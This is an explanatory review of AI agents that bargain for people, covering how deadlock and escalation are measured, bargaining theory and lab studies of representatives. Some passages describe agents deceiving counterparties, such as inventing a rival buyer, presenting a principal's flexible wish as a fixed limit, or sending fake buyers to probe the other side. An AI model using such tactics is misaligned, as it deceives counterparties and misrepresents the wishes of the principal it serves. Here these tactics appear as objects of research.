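# AI agents that bargain for people: hard tactics, deadlock and escalation

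## What delegated bargaining is and how harshness is measured

Delegated bargaining is negotiation through a go-between. People have long used lawyers, estate agents, union officials and diplomats to bargain for them. Some now use AI systems built on language models, which are programs that respond to text with text. The person or firm being represented is the *principal*. The AI system that bargains for them is the *agent*, and a person in the same job is a *human representative*. The other side is the *counterparty*, which may be a person or another principal's agent.

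People delegate bargaining for ordinary reasons. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on markets with AI agents, mentions the agent's cheaper time, its greater skill and the principal's wish to stay anonymous. The worry is that agents will bargain more harshly than their principals would have, with more pressure and bluffing, more failed deals and more disputes that escalate. Each part of that worry needs a definition before anyone can test it, and some obvious measures are misleading.

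### From mandate to binding deal

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, set up a small market in which 69 of its employees traded their own belongings through AI agents. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a conversation starts. Those instructions are the agent's *mandate*, meaning its goals, limits and style. Software then called on the agents in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Employees could not step in or approve anything during the trading. In one deal, the seller's agent asked about $75 for an old folding bicycle, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65.

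In other set-ups, the principal stays involved during the bargaining. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a private channel to a simulated user. On its turn, an agent could propose terms, consult the user or accept the standing proposal, and the user had to consent before an accepted deal became final.

An agent's mandate never covers everything its principal wants. Shahidi and colleagues separate two causes: the principal cannot spell out every preference, and the agent can misread the ones the principal states. So when an agent bargains harshly, the principal may have asked for it, or the agent may have resorted to it where its instructions left a gap.

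An agent's acceptance can bind its principal in law. In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that states can enact. Its scope includes AI and deals between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). Under the model law, a contract is not void merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another rule, whatever the system does counts as the act of the person using it, even if the outcome was unexpected. But an optional article stops the counterparty from relying on an action that the principal could not reasonably have expected, if the counterparty knew or should have known that the principal did not expect it.

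### Limits, surplus and the bargaining zone

Whether $65 was a good price for the folding bicycle depends on the worst terms each side would have accepted rather than make no deal. That limit is a party's *reservation value*. Rowe, in the MIT teaching note *More Terms in Negotiation*, ties it to the party's best alternative, because beyond that limit the party does better by taking the alternative than by continuing to negotiate.

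Suppose a seller will take $40 or more for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to $60. Any price from $40 to $60 leaves both at least as well off as no deal, and this range is the *bargaining zone*. At a price of *p* dollars, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 60 − *p*. Their total gain, the *surplus*, is $20 whatever the price. If they fail to trade, they forgo this $20.

Haggling over the price alone is *distributive* bargaining, since every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. *Integrative* bargaining trades across several issues, which can increase the total surplus. If the seller also has a lock worth $3 to the seller and $12 to the buyer, including it in the deal raises the surplus from $20 to $29. Rowe's examples come from house sales, where the seller may not care about the curtains and the buyer may not mind a later moving date. Rowe also points out that when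 the parties argue from fixed positions, neither side learns what the other really wants. Hard bargaining can therefore waste surplus even when the parties reach a deal, as when the bicycle sells for $50 without the lock and the extra $9 of surplus is lost.

### Why a no-deal rate does not measure deadlock

If the buyer's limit is $35 instead of $60, no price suits both sides, so no deal is the right result. If the agents agreed on $38 anyway, the seller would lose $2 and the buyer would lose $3.

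*Deadlock*, also called impasse in the research literature, here means no agreement although a bargaining zone exists. A raw no-deal rate combines deadlocks with correct refusals, which can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose there are 100 pairs of bargainers, and the seller's minimum is always $40. The buyer's maximum is $60 in 70 pairs and $35 in the other 30, so only the 70 have a bargaining zone. Careful agents correctly refuse all 30 trades without a zone and deadlock in 7 of the 70 with one, for a no-deal rate of 37 percent. Careless agents refuse only 16 of the 30 and deadlock in 14 of the 70, for a rate of 30 percent. The careless agents look more agreeable by this measure, but they deadlock twice as often and sign 14 deals that leave somebody worse off than no deal.

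Outside the laboratory, researchers usually cannot see each side's limits. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022), a review of research on failed negotiations, cites an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations, 55 percent of which ended without a deal. Researchers cannot tell from that figure alone how many were deadlocks.

Experimenters can set the limits themselves and count deadlocks exactly, but standard negotiation exercises push people towards agreement through wide bargaining zones and instructions to keep going until there is a deal. Schweinsberg and colleagues describe a cross-cultural experiment in which 29 percent of negotiations failed. For the follow-up, the researchers told participants that their goal was to negotiate an agreement worth as many points as possible, and stated the minimum they had to gain. Only one of 87 negotiations then failed. A mandate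 can also push an AI agent towards agreement, so a low deadlock rate may reflect what agents were told about walking away rather than how gently they bargain.

Schweinsberg and colleagues also object to treating every failure inside a bargaining zone as a mistake. Someone may refuse a profitable deal to look tough to the wider market, or to punish an insult. When they surveyed people about their latest failed negotiation, only one side had wanted the failure in 39 percent of cases, both sides had wanted it in 17 percent, and neither had wanted it in 44 percent. An agent that follows its principal's considered instructions to walk away has not failed its principal, though the surplus from that deal is still lost.

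### Contentious tactics, escalation and referral

Much of the vocabulary for harshness comes from psychologists Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin's account of social conflict. In *Social Conflict*, Pruitt (2007) restates their view that a party to a conflict can yield, do nothing, look for a solution acceptable to both sides, or contend, which means trying to impose its will.

*Contentious tactics* are moves meant to make the other side yield. They include extreme opening offers, threats, false deadlines, claims that a position is fixed, and deception. They need not sound hostile. Carnegie Mellon University's course handout *Contentious Tactics, From Light to Heavy* (2014) begins its list with ingratiation, the use of compliments and favours to get something out of the other party. Friendly wording is therefore weak evidence that an agent is bargaining softly. Pruitt defends contention in moderation,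 because people who insist on what matters to them force a proper discussion and often a reasonable compromise.

In Pruitt's definition, *escalation* occurs when a party uses heavier tactics than before, such as a demand in place of a request or a threat in place of an angry statement. Usually both sides escalate, each in response to the other's last move. His example is a Kentucky coal mine where miners held 27 wildcat strikes between 1978 and 1980. Management fired miners and took the union to court, 115 miners spent a night in jail, and bomb threats, sabotage and theft followed. The University of Oregon course outline *Social Conflict* adds that the issues multiply and broaden, more people join in, and the aim shifts from doing well to hurting the other side. An extreme opening offer is contentious but not an escalation, because there are no earlier tactics to compare it with. A short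 game about one price leaves little room for a dispute to grow, so a lack of escalation there is not very informative.

Talks can also deadlock without escalating. Pruitt describes contract talks in which both teams want an agreement but only defend their lists of demands, until the chief negotiators meet quietly over dinner and work something out.

In writing about software, "escalation" means an automated system passing a case to a human. This report uses the word differently, and calls it a *referral* when an agent hands a decision back to its principal. Shahidi and colleagues count knowing when to defer among the central problems of agent design. An agent that refers more decisions is not bargaining more harshly, and may well be bargaining less harshly.

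### The usual measures

Most studies use some selection from the following list. The examples assume the bicycle with limits of $40 and $60.

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opening extremity | Share of the bargaining zone that the first offer claims | The seller's agent opens at $58, claiming 90 percent |
| Mean concession | Distance from first to last offer, divided by the number of later offers | Offers of $58, $55, $53 and $52 give $2 |
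| Claimed fixed positions | Statements that a party cannot or will not move | "I can't go below $55" |
| Threats | Harm announced in case the other side does not yield | A bad review unless the price drops |
| Deception | False or misleading statements | An invented rival buyer |
| Walk-aways | Talks that one side breaks off | The buyer's agent leaves at $52 |
| Deal rate | Share of talks that end in agreement | 63 of 100 pairs trade |
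| Surplus lost | Possible joint gain minus actual joint gain | $20 if there is no sale |

Some of these measures are not straightforward. Mean concession shrinks when an agent spreads the same total over more offers. The seller's agent above concedes $6 in three steps, a mean of $2. Over six steps the mean would be $1, which looks twice as tough. Claimed fixed positions need to be checked against the mandate, since some limits are real. For this reason Pan and colleagues single out *preference hardening*, in which an agent presents its principal's flexible wish as a fixed limit.

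Measuring deception requires a judge to read the transcripts, and research teams with different judges could report very different rates of deception from the same conversations. Pan and colleagues used a language model as the judge, after comparing four candidates with one author's labels for 229 turns of negotiation. The best candidate had an F1 score of 0.898 and the worst 0.156, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

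An agent's average gain depends on whether failed talks are counted. Suppose a stubborn agent holds out for $58 and sells the bicycle in half of its talks, while an easy-going agent always settles at $50. Among completed sales, the stubborn agent earns its principal $18 and the easy-going agent $10. Over all talks, the stubborn agent averages only $9, and half of the joint surplus is lost. Schweinsberg and colleagues recommend reporting averages with and without failed talks, along with the number of failures in each condition. Of the 1,015 studies they coded, 585 did not mention impasses in their results.

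The measures also don't have to move together. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) tested people, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that bargain by calculating probabilities) in the same trading game. The Bayesian agents pushed hard for surplus and often rejected offers. People made concessions out of fairness, and the language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Total surplus could be similar despite these differences, so surplus alone can't show whether bargaining has become harsher.

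### Harsher than whom?

"Delegation increases threats" means that agents make more threats for a group of principals than those same principals would make if they bargained for themselves. The comparison has to involve the same principals because principals differ, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that an experiment by Imas and colleagues found that some of the differences survive delegation. If pushy people adopt agents first, a market with agents will look harsher even if the agents change nothing. Randomly assigning people to delegate or to bargain in person removes that problem.

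The comparison must also hold the other party fixed. To measure the effect of one person's decision to use an agent, a study should compare an agent bargaining with a person to two people bargaining with each other. If everyone delegates, the relevant case is two agents bargaining with each other. The answers could differ, partly because a principal may use a delegate to commit to a position.

Few studies make exactly this comparison, so it matters what each one measures its agents' harshness or gentleness against. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. Its 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and in one of their three games each could let an AI delegate take any turn. The baseline without AI came from an earlier study of different people, with the same recruitment criteria and pay. The result also reflects the effect of having access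 to a delegate, not necessarily of using one, since about 35 percent of participants never used it to make a proposal.

Other studies are further from comparing agents with the principals they serve. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compares agents with unrelated people. Anthropic compared a stronger Claude model with a weaker one, and had no market in which the employees haggled for themselves. Pan and colleagues compared agents with and without a user present. Both of their conditions involve delegation, so a difference between them measures the effect of the user's involvement, not the effect of delegating.

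*When LLM Agents Negotiate* measures agents against a theoretical equilibrium rather than against human bargaining. The equilibrium is how fully rational parties would bargain in the same game. This standard is sensible for a firm that only wants good terms, but an agent could match the equilibrium and still be much harsher than the purchasing manager it replaced.

Automation lets firms bargain with suppliers too small to be worth a person's time, and Shahidi and colleagues likewise expect agents to take on tasks that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Without the agent, many of these buyers would have paid the listed price or gone without. Because more transactions now involve haggling, the total number of threats and failed talks can rise even if agents are gentler than human hagglers. A study that only compares agents with humans could miss that increase.

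## What theory predicts when both sides delegate

Economists can use a model to compare the same two principals with and without delegation, which few studies of real bargaining do. Delegation adds deadlocks in some models, calms disputes in others and makes no difference in a few. The result depends heavily on whether the counterparty can see an agent's mandate and whether the principal can change it once talks have begun.

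### The advantage of an agent who cannot yield

The idea that delegation makes bargaining tougher goes back at least to *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Schelling (1956). He asked why anyone concedes when both sides know that a range of prices would suit them both. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, the seller would take $16,000, and each knows the other's limit. The buyer can call $16,000 a final offer, but the seller has no reason to believe it, since the buyer would still gain by paying $19,000.

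Now suppose the buyer is a company whose board has authorized an agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, it can only choose between $16,000 and no sale, so the agent gains from having less authority. An agent's incentives can also differ from the principal's. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten to sue over an accident more convincingly than a driver can, because the insurer has a reputation to protect in later cases.

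Limited authority can also make threats less effective. If trade negotiators' instructions cover only cheese and car tariffs, a threat about another tariff achieves little because they have no power to respond to it. So a rigid mandate can discourage contentious tactics, although it can also be used as one.

The tactic works only if the counterparty sees the limit and has not already committed itself. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter in a culture where a signed final offer is absolutely binding. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, there is no sale, although both wanted one.

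The economist Vincent Crawford modeled this collision formally in 1982, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) restates his model in a simpler form. Both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the surplus, each side privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. The loss is either zero or more than the whole surplus, and *q* is the probability of the larger loss. Each side is betting that it will be unable to back down while the other still can.

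For any *q* between 0 and 1, the model has an equilibrium in which the parties deadlock with probability *q*². In equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock. The risk remains even when *q* is small, because a bargainer who can usually withdraw a bold demand has little to lose by making one.

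### A $100 game

Two principals must divide $100, and each gives its agent a mandate without seeing the other's. A tough mandate requires the agent to insist on $70, while a flexible one allows it to give way. The table lists the first principal's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second principal flexible | Second principal tough |
|---|---|---|
| First principal flexible | $50, $50 | $30, $70 |
| First principal tough | $70, $30 | $0, $0 |

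Neither mandate is always better. Against a flexible agent, a tough one earns $70 instead of $50. Against a tough agent, a flexible one earns $30 instead of nothing. If the counterparty is tough with probability *p*, the expected payoffs are:

- tough mandate: 70(1 − *p*)
- flexible mandate: 30*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 − 20*p*

If both principals follow the same strategy, these two amounts must be equal in equilibrium. Otherwise both would pick the better mandate, and each would then want to switch. Setting 70 − 70*p* equal to 50 − 20*p* gives *p* = 0.4, so both agents are tough, and deadlock, in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of cases. Each principal expects 70 × 0.6 = $42, compared with $50 if both agents were flexible. The $8 difference is entirely due to deadlock, which loses the two principals an average of 16 percent of $100, or $8 each.

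The game also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one principal is always tough and the other always flexible. Strangers usually have no way to settle who plays which part.

Higher demands make deadlock more likely and leave both principals worse off, because a tough agent gains more from a flexible counterparty and an agent that yields keeps less. If the tough mandate insists on *D* dollars and leaves the rest to a flexible counterparty, the same steps give *p* = (*D* − 50)/50. At $60, 4 percent of talks deadlock. At $90, each side is tough 80 percent of the time, 64 percent of talks deadlock, and each principal expects $18.

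Real mandates vary in how tough they are. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) models each side as choosing how tough to be, with more toughness always adding to the risk of breakdown. The only equilibrium is an equal split, so their toughness gives neither side a larger share, but both still bear the risk.

### Agents that sometimes give in

The $100 game assumes that a tough agent never softens. An AI agent might soften, for example if the counterparty argues it out of its position. Schelling describes using this defence against human bargainers by showing them that they have misread their own commitment or that its wording allows a concession.

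Softer agents do not necessarily deadlock less often. Suppose that when two tough agents meet, each holds firm with probability *h*. If only one softens, it gets $30 and the other gets $70. If both soften, they split the money equally. Flexible agents still give way without waiting to see whether the other side would soften.

With *h* = 0.5, two tough agents deadlock a quarter of the time and earn their principals $37.50 each on average, which is more than the $30 a principal gets by sending a flexible agent against a tough one. Against a flexible agent, a tough agent still earns $70, while a flexible one earns $50. The agents' unreliability therefore makes a tough mandate safer to give, and both principals always choose it. The deadlock rate rises from 16 to 25 percent, and each side's expected payoff falls from $42 to $37.50. In this version of the game, deadlock peaks at 40 percent when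 *h* is about 0.63, and falls below 16 percent only when *h* is under 0.4.

The problem disappears when agents almost never hold firm. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that as both sides' power to commit goes to zero, every equilibrium approaches the generalized Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing the surplus according to bargaining power.

Dutta also finds that deadlock can disappear without such weak commitments. In this case, the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before they decide whether to concede. A greedier demand is then harder to accept, so the other side is more likely to stand its ground. This is enough to rule out deadlock if both sides face the same uncertain cost.

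### Visible, hidden and changeable mandates

Suppose one principal in the $100 game can commit first and show the mandate to the other. If that mandate is tough, the second principal will choose a flexible one, which yields $30, because a tough one yields nothing. If the first mandate is flexible, the second principal will choose a tough one and leave the first with $30. The first principal therefore commits to toughness, and the two always reach a deal that splits the money $70 to $30. The high deal rate doesn't show that the second principal does worse than in the game with simultaneous mandates, where each principal expected $42.

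Visible mandates can also support fairer results. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, show that when everyone knows the contracts between principals and agents, any Pareto optimal outcome (one where neither side can gain without the other losing) can become the unique equilibrium of a delegation game. In the $100 game, principals could use a conditional mandate to split equally with any agent that has the same mandate and insist on $70 against anyone else. If both principals use it, each gets $50. A principal who switched to a tough mandate would get nothing, and one who switched to a flexible mandate would get $30. This works only if the agents can read each other's mandates and trust what they read.

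A principal cannot influence the counterparty by choosing a tougher mandate if the mandate is secret. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that hidden contracts then give no commitment power if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and if everyone knows that a contract solves the usual problems between them. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. Contract terms that exist for other reasons can then commit the agent. For example, a spending cap meant to guard against an AI agent's mistakes may also commit it in bargaining.

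Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, find another exception. In their example, one player offers the other either $1 or $5 out of $6, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. A person bargaining alone would accept $1, but a delegate paid only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one would turn it down. Even if the proposer cannot see the contract, the delegate's presence suggests such a contract, because nobody would pay for a delegate just to accept $1. This inference is much weaker for AI agents, because people also use them to save time.

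A mandate that the principal can rewrite is a weak commitment too. If two tough agents deadlock and refer the decision back, both principals have a reason to relent because they prefer some deal to none. Bester and Sákovics (2000), in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, study a seller whose intermediary can break off talks to renegotiate its instructions. They find that the time this takes preserves part of the commitment. Changing an AI agent's prompt may take seconds, which preserves less of it. Mandates were harder to change in Anthropic's market, where employees could not intervene during trading.

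### Deals lost to private information

So far, each side has known what a deal was worth to the other. When those values are private, deals can fail even if neither side asks its agent to be tough. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers one seller and one buyer who each know their own valuation of an object but only the range of the other's. If the two ranges overlap and every value in them is possible, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. The proof assumes that both sides bargain in their own interest and take part only if they expect not to lose.

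For example, suppose the bicycle seller has a $40 limit and the buyer has a $60 limit, but each knows only that the other's limit could be anything from $0 to $100, with all values equally likely. Both submit a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. The seller gains by asking for more than the true limit, and the buyer gains by offering less. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite cite, a seller with limit *s* asks for ⅔*s* + 25, and a buyer with limit *b* offers ⅔*b* + 8.33. The bicycle seller therefore asks for $51.67 and the buyer offers $48.33, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of $20.

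In this equilibrium the two sides trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least $25. No other procedure does better on average in this example. About 44 percent of the pairs that have a bargaining zone still deadlock, but most of these have little to gain, so the loss is about 16 percent of the possible surplus.

Exaggeration would remain a problem even if an AI agent always revealed its mandate truthfully, because the principal could gain by putting a false limit in the mandate.

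The result has exceptions. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that people value an extra dollar equally however much money they have, and find cases where fully efficient trade is possible. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa (2026) points out that most real negotiations cover several issues, a case economists have studied much less. An agent may also know things its own principal does not. In *Delegated Bargaining*, Kosterina (2021) models a biased agent with better information about the cost of agreement, and finds some equilibria with immediate agreement and others with wasteful delay.

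### Representatives who calm a dispute

In *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), the law professors Gilson and Mnookin argued that lawyers, who have a reputation for making disputes worse, can also make peace between clients who could not do it themselves. In their litigation game, Able and Baker dispute $100, and each holds evidence that would help the other. If both disclose everything, a judge awards them $50 each. If both hide what they can, each spends $15 obtaining the other's evidence and ends up with $35. If only one hides evidence, that side gets $70 and the other gets $15. Each client does better by hiding evidence whatever the other does, so two rational clients will both hide it and end up with $35 each instead of $50.

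A contract to cooperate would help little, because a judge often cannot tell whether someone has broken it. Clients can instead hire lawyers known for cooperating. Gilson and Mnookin assume that clients reveal their choice of lawyer before the case begins, and that a client who has chosen a cooperative lawyer can switch for free if the opponent has chosen an aggressive one. After that, neither client can change lawyers. Under these assumptions, choosing a cooperative lawyer is safe, and both clients do so.

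The lawyer's reputation serves as a bond because it brings in higher fees and the lawyer would lose it by turning aggressive at a client's request. The opposing lawyer can usually detect such a betrayal, even if no court could prove it. The arrangement can still fail if both lawyers prolong the fight to earn more fees, or if an important client pressures a cooperative lawyer into fighting. Croson and Mnookin later tested the argument in the laboratory in *Does Disputing through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (1997).

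The best response to a tough opponent is to give way in the $100 mandate game and to fight back in the litigation game. In the mandate game, giving way to a tough agent earns $30 and resisting earns nothing, so a visible commitment to toughness wins a concession. In the litigation game, staying open against an opponent who hides evidence earns $15 and fighting back earns $35, so the same commitment starts a fight. Predicting how tough agents will affect a market therefore requires knowing what a party gets by resisting.

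A lawsuit also has many moves, so a dispute can escalate. Gilson and Mnookin discuss tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. It can sustain cooperation in a long relationship, but if one side mistakes a fair move for a hostile one and retaliates, the two can keep punishing each other even though neither wanted a fight. Most of the other models here end when a deal fails, so they explain little about escalation.

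### Cheaper bargaining and more completed trades

Economists who study AI agents also have a reason to expect more agreement. Finding a partner, haggling and writing a contract take effort, so some trades used to be too small to bother with. Cheap agents make them worthwhile. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could also start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 and talk to many landlords at once.

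A deadlock with one landlord matters less to a tenant whose agent is still talking to nine others. Good alternatives also limit what a tough counterparty can demand. In Bester and Sákovics's model, a seller gains less from delegating when search is more efficient. If people trust their agents enough to tell them what they really want, the agents have more information to use when they trade concessions on one issue for gains on another. However, Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent may withhold some of this information from a seller to get a better price.

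Bargaining agents can raise both the deadlock rate and the number of trades. Suppose 10 of 100 in-person talks deadlock, leaving 90 trades. If cheap agents raise the number of talks to 1,000 and the deadlock rate to 16 percent, there are 840 trades.

Shahidi and colleagues note that AI can make cover letters so easy to write that they flood employers and make good candidates harder to find. Parallel talks also distort measures such as the share of talks that end in a deal. If every buyer's agent negotiates with ten sellers over one purchase, at least 90 percent of talks end without a deal, even when every buyer gets what they wanted.

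### Which assumptions AI agents change

In the $100 game, principals are tough 40 percent of the time because each weighs the odds. AI mandates are easy to copy, so a popular template or a provider's default prompt could give thousands of agents the same instructions without any principal weighing the odds. If 70 percent of agents were tough, 49 percent of talks would deadlock, and tough agents would average $21 while flexible ones averaged $36. Principals who knew this would switch to flexible mandates, but someone who sells one bicycle a year sees too few results to learn that flexible agents earn more.

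An agent also loses little by waiting. Shahidi and colleagues note that people in classic bargaining models are impatient because their time is scarce, whereas an agent's main constraint is computing power. An agent that can repeat its offer for weeks has less reason to concede, unless its principal is in a hurry. The extra time could also help two agents find a trade that hurried people would have missed.

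The counterparty usually cannot read an agent's system prompt, so a claim such as "I can't go below $70" is hard to check. Any agent can make that claim, and a counterparty that has heard many false ones may ignore a true one. A bargainer could test such claims with fake buyers. Schelling asked whether bargainers face any penalty for sending one to find out how far the other side will go. Sending human representatives takes time and money, but a bargainer could send a hundred software agents in an afternoon.

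Gilson and Mnookin's conditions for lawyers to act as peacemakers look harder for AI agents to meet. A principal may be able to replace an agent or rewrite its mandate halfway through a dispute, whereas a client who changes lawyers has to pay the new one to learn the case. A model's maker might care about its reputation for fair dealing, but the principal writes the agent's mandate. Shahidi and colleagues suggest attaching reputations to verified identities, which could give counterparties a record to consult. An AI agent has no personal interest in legal fees, but a provider that charges by usage would earn more from longer disputes.

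### Testable predictions

Experiments could check the following predictions, most of which require the researcher to control the mandates and know both sides' limits.

- When principals choose mandates secretly and agents hold firm, deadlocks should occur mainly between two tough agents. Tough agents should earn more than flexible ones against flexible counterparties.
- Showing one side's tough mandate before the other side chooses should reduce deadlock and make the split less equal. If it provokes more toughness instead, the situation is closer to the litigation game.
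- Cheap changes to mandates during talks should reduce both deadlock and the advantage of a tough mandate.
- Principals who learn that tough agents sometimes soften should give tough mandates more often. Deadlock should be highest at a middling level of firmness.
- With private limits, deals should fail most often where the bargaining zone is narrow, even without tough instructions.
- Agents with a known record of cooperation should calm disputes, but less so if principals can replace them partway through.
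- Cheaper bargaining should increase the number of completed trades, even where the share of talks that deadlock also rises.

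## Laboratory experiments with human and programmed representatives

Laboratory experiments come closest to testing predictions like these. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied people who bargain for a group, mostly to learn how these representatives behave. In newer experiments, people write instructions for a program that will act for them. These experiments are about the principal, because a simple program does whatever its instructions specify.

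The results conflict. Representing others usually makes people somewhat tougher, but in one well-known experiment it made them more willing to yield. People who programmed an agent made fairer offers in some studies and authorized more deception in another. Differences in what principals asked for, and how precisely they had to ask, seem to explain much of the conflict.

### Accountability to constituents

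A union negotiator has to take a deal back to the members and defend it. Psychologists call the members *constituents* and the duty to answer to them *accountability*. Constituents are principals, and a negotiator usually answers to several at once.

Studies typically find that accountability makes people bargain more competitively. O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, replicated this among people negotiating alone. Teams reacted differently, because the pressure spread across the members and each felt little responsibility for the outcome.

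In *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation*, Druckman (1993) pooled 25 years of bargaining experiments to compare the size of eight influences on *yielding*, roughly how far negotiators moved from their opening positions. Druckman expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no effect. In the table, the condition that made people yield less is named first.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
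|---|---|
| Planning a strategy beforehand, or only studying the issues | 0.39 |
| Competitive orientation, or cooperative | 0.39 |
| Negotiating before an audience, or in private | 0.28 |
| Representing a group, or only oneself | 0.24 |
| Large issues, or small | 0.13 |

If the two groups are the same size and scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that about 69 percent of people who bargain for themselves yield more than the average representative does. For a competitive orientation, the figure is about 80 percent. Representation ranked seventh of the eight influences. Druckman used this result to challenge the psychologists Blake and Mouton, who had argued that loyalty to the group explains why representatives compete. Their experiments had mixed representation with other factors, such as how the representatives prepared and whether the problem allowed any compromise.

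The effects also varied widely around the average. The strongest, 0.53, came from an experiment in which children divided resources with their teammates present. The most negative correlation, −0.46, came from Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's *Accountability to Constituents: A Two-Edged Sword* (1984), in which representatives yielded more than people bargaining for themselves. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt varied whether negotiators expected to cooperate with the other side in future. Accountable negotiators reached better joint deals than unaccountable ones when they expected to cooperate, but accountability led to contentious tactics and poor joint results when they did not. This evidence suggests that accountability makes people try harder to do what they think the situation and their constituents call for, whether that is to fight or to cooperate.

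Instructions from superiors had some of the largest effects in the collection. In a 1971 experiment by Organ, teammates who ranked above the negotiators in a simulated organization told them, just before the talks, to be cooperative or competitive. These instructions had a correlation of 0.66 with yielding. The correlation was only 0.21 in an earlier experiment by Druckman, which sorted people by their self-reported attitudes. The journal version, Druckman (1994), likewise reports that orientation mattered most when constituents or the experimenter communicated it. Negotiators' instructions seem to matter more than their own dispositions. This is probably the most useful result in the older literature for AI agents, since a mandate is such an instruction.

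The review *Negotiating as a Group Representative* reports that hawkish constituents, who want a hard line, sway representatives more than dovish ones do.

Real representatives usually face several pressures at once. Druckman also ran a simulated international conference on industrial emissions, with scientists and diplomats as delegates. In one version, delegates studied the issues beforehand and ended the talks under a deadline and light media coverage. In another, they planned strategies and ended with heavy coverage and no deadline. The correlation between version and yielding was 0.59, almost twice the average of 0.31 for influences that researchers had tested one at a time. The delegates did not consider being the main representative an important reason for their decisions.

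Deadlines may also affect representatives differently, so a deadline that helps two individuals agree can't be relied on to help their representatives agree. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* describes an experiment with the payoffs of the game of chicken, which has the same structure as the $100 mandate game. Time pressure made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves, but its effect depended on whether they were accountable to others.

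Accountability can affect honesty as well as toughness. In *Constituency Norms Facilitate Unethical Negotiation Behavior through Moral Disengagement*, Aaldering, Zerres and Steinel (2020) found that merely having a constituency made negotiators more willing to use unethical tactics. Representatives whose constituents had a relaxed attitude to such tactics used them more, because they found it easier to excuse themselves. Constituents who favoured competitive bargaining, without endorsing anything unethical, had a similar effect. A principal who writes "be tough" may therefore also get unethical tactics from a human representative.

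Some of this pressure comes from the representative's own position. Van Kleef, Steinel and colleagues (2007) had 114 people represent a group in talks with a simulated opponent. Representatives on the margins of their group sent more competitive messages and fewer cooperative ones, perhaps because they had more to prove. An AI agent has no standing in a group to protect, so this part of the accountability effect has no obvious counterpart in software. But language models learn from human writing, and a model given the role of a union negotiator might still imitate how union negotiators behave.

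### Delegates in economic games

Economists have also studied delegation in experiments with money at stake and a surplus of known size. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers who acted through a delegate kept a larger share. Responders may have been reluctant to reject a low offer because doing so would also hurt the delegate, who may not deserve it. If so, the advantage should shrink with AI agents, because a refusal does not hurt software.

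Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining Through Agents*, found that bargaining was less efficient when principals used agents than when they met face to face. One would expect such losses from Schelling's argument about agents who cannot yield. But using agents also kept the principals apart. People who meet can read each other's reactions and explain themselves, so part of the loss may come from the lack of direct contact.

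In Croson and Mnookin's 1997 experiment, by contrast, participants cooperated more when they could act through cooperative agents than when they acted for themselves. The experiment tested Gilson and Mnookin's theory of cooperative lawyers as peacemakers, using a prisoner's dilemma like their litigation game. The result may not carry over to current AI agents, because the theory's conditions are harder for them to meet.

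### Fairer offers from programmed agents

A human delegate has a conscience, a reputation and often a fee. Researchers can remove all three from a negotiation by having people program a machine to represent them. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) compared people who programmed an agent in this way with people who dealt with others directly.

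People who used agents made fairer offers in both the ultimatum game and the impunity game. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses gives up only their own share, and the proposer keeps the rest. Proposers in that game have no reason to fear refusal, so their fairer offers can't have been an attempt to avoid it.

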